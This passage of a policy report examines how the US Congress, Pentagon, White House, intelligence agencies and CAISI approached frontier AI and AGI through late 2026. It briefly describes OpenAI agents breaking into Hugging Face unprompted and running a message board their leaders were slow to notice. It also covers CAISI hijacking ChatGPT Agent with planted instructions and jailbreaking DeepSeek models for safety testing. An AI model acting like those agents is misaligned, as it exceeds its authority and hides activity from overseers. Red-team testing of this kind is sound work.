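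The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to open debate on its own version had failed by falling short of the 60 votes needed. The vote was 50 to 46, with Democrats objecting to Trump's military action against Iran and to the bill's cost. In November the Senate's budget writers still referred to the bill by its number, which suggests that it had not yet become law. It is unclear whether negotiators had agreed on a common text by early December. A bill still unfinished then would not be unusually late, since Congress finished the previous year's act in mid-December. But if the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January, it will expire and the next Congress will have to start again.

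### Where the money goes

The Pentagon began buying frontier AI on a large scale in the summer of 2025. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same limit. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies to use their technology in classified work, including planning operations and aiming weapons, according to *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The seven were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, a start-up called Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI; Anthropic was not among them.

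The Pentagon also gave ordinary staff access to the models through its GenAI.mil platform. Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, claimed in September that up to 2 million people a week were using it. He estimated that about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the platform opened. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported these figures, which nobody outside the Pentagon has confirmed. They count users and don't measure how much work the models do. Stanley's examples of that work were projects in intelligence, logistics and combat, and a trial to speed up contracting.

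The administration has asked for about $55 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other weapons that can operate without constant human control. That is more than 240 times the group's previous yearly budget of about $225 million.

However, Congress has to approve a request before anyone can spend the money. Trump asked for $1.5 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. Both chambers left the $350 billion out of their defence bills. For the planned Golden Dome missile shield, the administration sought about $17.5 billion, nearly all of it through reconciliation, but the House bill contains less than $400 million.

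The Senate's budget writers were more generous. *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, shows that they moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into the regular budget, including $9.4 billion for Golden Dome. It lists drones among their priorities, but not AI. In the committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they warned that one-time payments alone would not achieve any of their aims.

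Very little of the publicly known funding concerns AGI. The contracts buy access to companies' existing models or their next releases. The Autonomous Warfare Group would spend its money on weapons, and a drone that can recognise a tank needs a small, reliable program more than a machine that can do an office worker's job. Congress set aside no money for the one body it told to think about AGI.

This conclusion needs caution because the classified part of the budget may include work on AGI and because, as CNAS argues, experience with current models could help the armed forces adopt AGI faster. Stanley lent some support to the second reason when he said the Pentagon wants to "harness" the commercial lead of American companies. Under that approach, the companies build AGI if anyone does, and the Pentagon is ready to use it. The approach works only if the companies agree to the Pentagon's terms.

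### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic did not agree. It later stated in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it had then offered to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

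Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons by themselves. He accepted that military decisions belong to the armed forces, and said the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out. A general who relies on a model in wartime must know that it will not refuse an order because of a company's rule.

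In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would push Claude out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, and Amodei objected that the label treated Claude as a danger to national security while the order would treat it as essential. Hegseth chose the label, and on 4 March he sent Anthropic two formal notices under different laws. A few days earlier, American forces had used Claude in planning the first strikes on Iran.

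The two notices led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations in August and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Her ruling remains in force.

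The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case concerned a law on the security of government purchases, which covers the danger that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" broadly, to include arranging or controlling how the product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, because Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that the company might block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought intentions did not matter under this law.

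Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. This is the central question in the case, and her reading seems closer to the label's purpose. Officials have traditionally used the label against foreign adversaries, who hide what they do to a product, while Anthropic stated its limits during contract negotiations. But the majority has a point about the practical danger, because a soldier whose software won't work is in the same trouble whether or not the supplier warned the Pentagon.

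On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading could extend the law to almost any government contractor, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. The majority had treated such lapses as harmless because following the procedure would not have changed his decision. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

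For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in military work. The appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

In this dispute, the Pentagon had a contract and an urgent need, but still could not get the model on its own terms. It could punish the company by refusing to buy from it, but that also meant giving up one of the leading models. That loss is tolerable when several suppliers offer models of similar quality. The dispute concerned an existing model, and neither side's legal case depends on AGI, but a more capable model would make the Pentagon's problem worse. If a single company had AGI and objected to how the Pentagon meant to use it, a blacklist would hurt the Pentagon more than the company.

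### The five tests

By December 2026, Congress had clearly met two of the five tests of recognition. It made an official statement by including AGI in Section 1535, and it made particular people responsible by naming the committee's members and co-chairs.

Congress did less well on money and access. It funds the Pentagon's AI and ordered a framework for assessing it, but gave the AGI committee no money and no right to examine unreleased models. It has ordered others to plan for AGI but has not produced or approved a plan itself, which earns partial credit at most. It has also made only partial use of its binding powers. It has barred the Pentagon from using certain foreign models and told it to impose security standards on its suppliers, but has passed no law on how American companies develop frontier models.

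Leaving aside the NSA, the Pentagon's record is almost the reverse. Hegseth's strategy is an official statement that AI will change warfare, so the Pentagon meets the first test. Responsibility for the use of AI is clear, since Stanley runs the AI office and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, also helps lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force. But there is no sign that the officials named in Section 1535 have taken up responsibility for AGI.

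The Pentagon has spent far more than Congress required on access to frontier models, mainly in order to use them. It does not yet have a common framework for testing them, and it has excluded Anthropic, a leading developer. It has published no plan for AGI, so it fails the fourth test, at least until the committee reports. On the fifth test, its treatment of Anthropic shows that it will use binding powers against an AI company. But it used them to remove a supplier that would not lift its usage limits, and it has not asked for powers to deal with the dangers of more capable systems.

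### What the next Congress could change

Democrats will take control of Congress from the Republicans in January 2027. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Republicans are described as having focused mostly on supporting innovation, and Democrats as wanting to add safeguards. Several bills and drafts were circulating by December, some with sponsors from both parties. The main ideas are:

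- federal safety standards for AI systems;
- continuous testing of frontier models by independent experts;
- a duty to report serious incidents;
- a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their systems after a breach.

A separate Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, introduced a bill in September to halt advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, and has called for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

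Some of these proposals would fill gaps that the tests reveal. Mandatory independent testing would replace voluntary access with a legal requirement. With incident reports, officials might have learned about OpenAI's runaway agents before Hugging Face told them. But none of the four main proposals would give the government a plan for AGI.

Hearings in the autumn drew more attention to the subject. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about fears that advanced chips had reached China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had shown why companies could not police themselves. Public opinion may also bring the subject more attention, since 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

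A federal AI bill faces large obstacles. Members of Congress have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules, or whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Trump prefers voluntary commitments and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Stanley argued the administration's side in September, calling a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" in the race with China.

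A defence act is harder to veto than a bill about AI alone, because it also authorises soldiers' pay and weapons. That makes it the most likely route for new rules on military AI, and perhaps for a revived version of Harrigan's proposal. The new armed services committees can start asking questions before there is a bill. The steering committee's report is due within their first month, and if it does not arrive, they can call the Deputy Secretary to explain why.

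## How the White House, the intelligence agencies and the federal testers have acted since 2025

Donald Trump returned to office promising to free AI companies from federal rules, and for more than a year he mostly did so. In June 2026 his administration began asking those companies to voluntarily give it an early look at their most capable models, and by the autumn it was also asking them to agree to outside audits. At the end of November the heads of two leading companies were calling for stricter limits than the president had been willing to set.

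### The Action Plan

In July 2025 Trump released the AI Action Plan, which the White House said identified nearly a hundred federal actions. In an opening statement in the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), he gave national security as the reason for the plan. He said breakthroughs in AI and other fields could "reshape the global balance of power", so the United States had to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He did not say how large a lead that would take, or what the government would do if a company built AGI.

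The plan had three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and much of it was about helping companies build faster. It also gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, who could decline to take part. It recommended high-security data centres for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

For the next ten months Trump kept removing rules. In December 2025 he signed an order to protect developers from states' differing AI laws. In March 2026 he proposed a framework for federal legislation. The White House's summary of that framework lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, but not the security of frontier models.

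### The orders of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was the first sign of a change. It asks developers for 30 days of early access to their models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month gives officials time to run their existing tests. It gives much less time for another purpose of early access, which is to let organisations such as hospitals and water companies repair the flaws that a new model can find.

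The text of the order, as the White House published it, also gave agencies these tasks:

- The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and the owners of critical infrastructure, which would search for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the repairs.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to issue binding directives on the defence of civilian government networks.
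- The Office of Personnel Management was to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.
- The Attorney General was to give priority to prosecuting anyone who used AI to break into a computer.

All of this concerns cybersecurity, including the framework for early access, which would not cover a model that excelled at biology or AI research but was ordinary at hacking. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also directed testers to examine chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI development. The instruction to prosecutors is also narrow, because it assumes that a person is using the AI. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and a prosecutor would probably have struggled to say who had committed the crime.

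Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Trump told the security agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, and to build high-security computing centres for later models. He also ordered a "strategic reserve" of AI experts from outside government. The orders for computing centres and a reserve amount to an official admission that the agencies were short of secure computing and experts.

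Under other clauses, agencies must make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier, and these clauses extend a similar approach to the intelligence agencies. They give the government leverage only over companies that want its business.

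The White House addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the directors of the CIA, the FBI and the personnel office, but not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains CAISI.

### The secret testing framework

The framework for early access was due on 1 August. The administration met the deadline but refused to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

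Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models of American developers and exempt cheaper ones. That would leave out Chinese models that anyone can download, though the government can test those without permission.

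The secrecy has critics and at least one defender. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable for a technology with both civilian and military uses, but objects that officials have kept the rules secret along with the tests. She notes that American export law has for decades published its thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Companies could therefore work out their obligations without learning any secrets. She wants a similar public threshold for AI.

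Semafor's columnist replies that officials have little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, the framework is useful mainly because it gives the government early knowledge of new capabilities for cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to classify the test results, but De Mooy asks only for the threshold and the procedure. Under the order, a developer can ask whether its own model is covered, but members of Congress and the public have no similar way to check whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

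De Mooy also disputes that the arrangement has been voluntary. In the weeks before the framework was due, she writes, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before opening it to others. She thinks companies complied because resisting would have been worse for them. If her account is right, the government can stop a model and has no published rule for when to do so. The clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out mandatory licensing applies only to that order's section on frontier models, so officials can still use export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

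### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also made it the industry's main government contact for testing, responsible for signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of their models.

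A typical test has four stages:

1. A developer that has signed an agreement gives CAISI access to a model, sometimes before its release. If the developer has published the weights, CAISI can download them without asking.
2. Staff put questions and practical tasks to the model, for example to find and exploit a flaw in a program, and compare its results with those of other models.
3. They try to get round the model's safeguards.
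4. They send their findings to the developer, and sometimes publish them.

In 2025 CAISI's testing found two previously unknown flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, its product that operates a web browser for the user. A skilled attacker could have combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent to control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

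CAISI studied DeepSeek's models in the same year, using downloaded weights. Agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks. When the testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. The study was useful to buyers, but CAISI conducted it after DeepSeek had released the models.

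CAISI cannot stop a release. No law requires a developer to submit a model or wait for the result, and if CAISI finds something alarming, it can only inform the company and other parts of the government. Voluntary testing works best in cases like ChatGPT Agent, where OpenAI wanted the flaws repaired as much as CAISI did. It is less reliable when a model is safe to sell in most respects but gives real help with a weapon, because it then depends on the goodwill of a developer that stands to lose money by waiting.

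Classified testing is mostly done by agencies other than CAISI. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency run the classified benchmark. They need only consult the Commerce Department, through the director of the standards institute that houses CAISI. The NSA is better placed to judge a cyber weapon, since it knows what real targets look like and what its own hackers can do. However, the benchmark does not cover biology or a model's tendency to escape control. For those risks, the government's main public route to testing a model is still through developers' agreements with CAISI.

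Some members of Congress want more than agreements, and De Mooy describes a bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Such a law would constrain developers only as far as the testers could keep up. If six companies each finished a covered model every two months, and each test took 30 days, the testers would have three models to examine at any time. With too few staff, they would have to delay releases or approve models without adequate testing, and the companies would press for approval.

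### The accord of September 2026 and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump signed both the order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

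Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors under the accord have no legally enforced standards to apply, and a company can ignore their findings without breaking the law. The accord does give officials a list of promises to check. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC in mid-October that the administration had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the promises.

Four days before the accord, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the US and Chinese governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the two sides planned another exchange by November, according to Axios and Reuters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the channel but also wants the United States to keep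 its export controls on chips.

Such a channel could calm Beijing after an AI of unknown origin attacked a Chinese network, but only once someone in Washington knew whose AI it was. In the Hugging Face case, finding that out took five days from the first public disclosure.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force on AI. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House did not publish its charter, but the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained a copy. The people known to take part are these:

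- *Chair:* Clayton.
- *Vice chairs:* Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management.
- *Other members:* Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and, as Carter reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.
- *Outside participants:* David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

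Under its charter, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force is to study the risks of AI to banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biological threats. It has 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is due in the first half of February 2027, with the exact date depending on whether the period began with the announcement or the first meeting.

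The force first met in the week of 12 October, when it adopted the charter and commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses of AI with both civilian and military value; and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include the danger that people lose control of an AI, which Executive Order 14409 left out. The force also set up committees on reporting and response, on protecting infrastructure, and on law enforcement.

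Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects rules for AI to grow out of dialogue with the companies and has pointed to the way the commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The commission's examiners can inspect a broker's books and the Federal Reserve can order a bank to change its practices, but the force has no comparable powers over AI companies. Its dialogue with them resembles financial supervision only if inspectors can step in when dialogue fails.

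Democratic Representative Lori Trahan similarly said that the force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority, and her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or publicity. Several influential Republican senators had not heard of the plan before Trump announced it, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. That could make it harder to turn the force's recommendations into law. Still, the force includes officials who run large departments, so it can do some things without Congress. Kupor's position is promising because the agencies need people who understand frontier models and his office sets the rules for hiring them.

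A memorandum of 13 October set up a counterpart at the Justice Department, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on 5 November. The task force includes members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division, coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, and serves as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated targets are people who misuse AI, including foreign spies, organised criminals and fraudsters. It is also meant to advise on legislation that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

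### What the intelligence agencies say and what they can use

In March 2025, the Director of National Intelligence's annual assessment of threats to the United States said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It also said that the Chinese armed forces probably planned to use large language models to spread false news and run fake online identities. These are smaller worries than the one in Senator Banks's letter, that a rival might gain a lasting lead through AI that improves itself.

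Clayton returned to similar themes in an interview on 16 October, when he named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China and said that AI "amplifies" existing cyber threats to water, electricity and defence networks. He also warned that models with published weights could serve "nefarious" purposes, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported.

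Clayton spoke most concretely about theft. Earlier that month the FBI had arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors allege that staff used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government. The charge has not yet been proved. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people would go to overtake the United States, but he did not claim that a foreign state was behind it.

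More is publicly known about the intelligence agencies' permission to use frontier models than about their use of them. Trump told the agencies in NSPM-11 to adopt the best commercial models quickly. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has deals to run outside companies' models on classified networks. The White House counts eight companies, while press reports at the time named seven. It is not publicly known which models the NSA has received under Executive Order 14409 before their release.

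The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a developer that submits a model for a safety check may also be giving the agency a tool for its attacks. The order addresses this by letting the terms of access cover "use" as well as confidentiality. Companies would have good reason to submit their models early if they trusted those terms. Otherwise they could decline, and the NSA would learn about their models no earlier than its adversaries.

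### How agencies learn that something has gone wrong

The Super Intelligence Force's charter raises the possibility of legally requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. It also mentions automated alerts. Officials were still discussing such a requirement in October 2026, which suggests how much they depend on companies to come forward. The AI Incident Reporting Act, another bill that De Mooy describes, would make the Commerce Department pass reports of serious incidents to congressional leaders.

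A duty to report covers only what a company has noticed, however, and OpenAI's leaders were slow to learn of their agents' message board. A law that punished late reports but set no standard for monitoring could give companies a reason to monitor less closely. Automated alerts sent directly to the government would avoid part of that problem, but someone there would have to be able to tell a serious warning from thousands of trivial ones.

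Some discoveries matter to national security even when no system has misbehaved. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. Experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. A rule limited to breaches and break-ins would not have required Anthropic to report the finding to the NSA, which is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive networks.

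### What the companies asked for in November

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that, on the day of that disclosure, three AI companies asked for strict limits. Their requests differed more than the headlines suggested.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block dangerous systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*). His November essay asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could temporarily halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain.

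In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that AI should leave people in charge of their own future, and that this is a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They propose shared standards under which laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold of capability. They also accept that countries have a growing security interest in building the most capable systems. That interest conflicts with the limit they propose, since each government will want its rivals to accept the limit first.

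Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that people must always control AI.

Amodei's proposal is the most specific and the easiest to test against the arguments about the American lead. He does not want AI development to stop, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful systems first. But no company wants to wait alone. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would make every American company wait, but it would not bind China. If the American lead is about six months, a single 90-day wait could use up half of it. Amodei therefore also supports three bills to tighten controls on chip exports,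 which lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence act.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules with fixed costs that smaller ones cannot afford. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had held the largest initial public offering in history two weeks earlier and its investors would gain from weaker competition. But the objection is strongest against rules that apply to every model. A law limited to the few most capable systems would mainly affect companies that already spend billions on training, though safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone can download and alter them.

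Sacks, an outspoken opponent of Amodei's plan, also helps to lead the council that is writing the risk study for the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton will get his account of the dangers from that council.

### The five tests

| | White House | Intelligence agencies | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statement | Met | Met | Met, for particular risks |
| Someone responsible | Met | Met for cyber tests | Met for unclassified tests |
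| Money and access | Partly met | Access partly met; money secret | Partly met |
| Plan for AGI | No public plan | Unknown | Not its task |
| Binding powers | Partly met | Not met | Not met |

The White House gets a partial mark for binding powers mainly because of the order that, according to De Mooy, shut down Anthropic's models. That order shows that officials will compel a company to act when they are worried enough. A president who had fully recognised the problem would also have asked Congress for a power designed for AI, with a threshold and a right of appeal. Trump has instead signed an order that disclaims such a power over new models and an accord that nobody can enforce.

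CAISI's weak marks reflect its limited powers more than its judgement. It has found real flaws and published useful comparisons, but it cannot compel a developer to submit a model or delay its release. The intelligence agencies have the best claim to early access, but they are the hardest to mark because they may have plans that outsiders will never read. Clayton's public remarks, though, have been about spies, hackers and foreign competitors.

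None of these bodies has published a plan for the arrival of AGI. The charter reportedly deals mostly with the risks that existing kinds of AI pose to existing systems, although a serious study of "model control" would come close to such planning. The Pentagon's report on AGI is due on 31 January, within about two weeks of the force's report. Emil Michael helps to lead the force and is by law a member of the Pentagon's committee, so he is the official best placed to notice if each group has left the planning to the other.

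## What forms a government project could take, and under what legal powers

Representative Harrigan's amendment would have had the Pentagon assess a centralised project to build AGI. Officials would first have had to work out what kind of project he meant, because a government can direct an industry in many ways, most of which leave the companies in private hands. The president could start some kinds of project under existing powers, while others would need an act of Congress. The most radical version, seizing companies without payment, would probably be unconstitutional even if Congress approved it.

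### Five degrees of control

The forms differ in who owns the model weights, who decides what to train, and who may use the result.

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who decides what to train | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and security conditions | The company | The company | Its customers, including the government on agreed terms |
| Soft nationalisation | The company, perhaps with the government as a shareholder | The company, within limits that officials set | Customers whom the government allows |
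| Public-private consortium | The members jointly, or each its own | A joint board | The members and the government |
| Single project under government direction | The government, or a contractor on its behalf | A director who answers to the president | Agencies the president chooses |
| Public ownership | The government | Managers whom the government appoints | Whoever Congress or the managers allow |

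The answers in the lower rows are the most likely, but Congress could choose others. Ownership also matters less than it seems, because under soft nationalisation a company could own its weights outright but have no right to sell the model.

Most existing arrangements, including the Pentagon's contracts for frontier models, belong in the first row. A supplier can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did, and the Pentagon must then buy elsewhere or find a way to compel the supplier.

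### Soft nationalisation

A government could take control of AI companies gradually, in many ways. It could place officials inside the laboratories, require permits for large training runs, require security clearances for key researchers, or decide who may buy a model. It could also demand a "golden share", which lets its holder veto major decisions. A company subject to all of these measures would have few decisions left to make, even though none of them is a takeover on its own.

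People who expect this course think a literal Manhattan Project is unrealistic for an industry of this size. In 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry to take over. Frontier AI employs tens of thousands of people, has absorbed enormous private investment, and in companies such as Google is integrated with products that have nothing to do with defence. Removing the laboratories from their companies would destroy shareholders' wealth, bring years of lawsuits and end the competition that most American politicians credit for the country's lead. The government has little reason to do this unless lesser measures fail to meet its security needs.

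This is a good forecast of what officials will try first, but a weaker one of whether lesser measures will be enough. Adding those measures one by one takes time, which a government might not have if it learned of a dangerous model late.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, sets out the likely order. The government first gains visibility, through reporting and tests. It then makes some training runs and releases conditional on its permission. In the third stage companies develop models in classified facilities, and the government directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis strikes. The article lists four events that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond:

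- a model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger;
- officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models;
- a rival, most likely China, achieves a breakthrough.

By December 2026 the first three had arguably happened: OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, Hugging Face had been attacked, and Claude had been used in the Iran war. The administration responded mostly with voluntary agreements and a task force. How far a government goes evidently also depends on whether its leaders dislike regulation.

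The government could become a shareholder in AI companies. The administration acquired stakes or golden shares in about a dozen companies in a year, including Intel and U.S. Steel, and senior officials held early talks with AI companies about shares or profits, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A stake gives the Treasury part of the profits, but it gives officials control over what a company trains only if it carries enough votes or a veto.

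### A consortium or an Apollo programme

In a consortium, companies pool some of their work and the government pays part of the cost. In 1987, for example, 14 American chip makers founded Sematech, and the Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year. The members shared research on manufacturing but kept their chip designs to themselves. AI companies could similarly share work on security and testing without pooling their model weights. A consortium that trained a joint model would be much harder to form, because each member would have to share the methods it hopes to profit from.

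*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a broader effort, modelled on the Apollo moon programme. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. They put the cost of both the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, or $100 billion today, but prefer Apollo because it was public, led by civilians and useful for many purposes.

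Critics of the Manhattan model make three objections. Secrecy and military control would make the public distrust AI, much as the association with weapons helped turn people against nuclear power. A contest in building power stations and data centres would favour China, which had planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. And AGI would be useful in so many fields that treating it as one decisive weapon would miss most of its value.

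Their programme would therefore help small businesses adopt AI, build up national data and energy supplies, and pay for safety research. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China succeeds with one of them. These spending plans follow from the adoption argument, and they address how to gain from AI better than who should control it. Chessen and Martell do not say who would own the weights of an AGI or who could stop a training run. They also hope that a peaceful image would calm Beijing, but this is doubtful. Apollo was openly a race with the Soviet Union, and Chinese officials would probably judge an American programme by what it could do.

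### A single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a more concentrated form, in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this. Such a project could still employ private companies, as the Army employed DuPont, but the government would choose the goal and hold the result.

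A single project would have no American rival to overtake it if its director paused for safety checks. But a single organisation usually backs a single technical approach, and if it chooses badly, nobody else is pursuing the better one.

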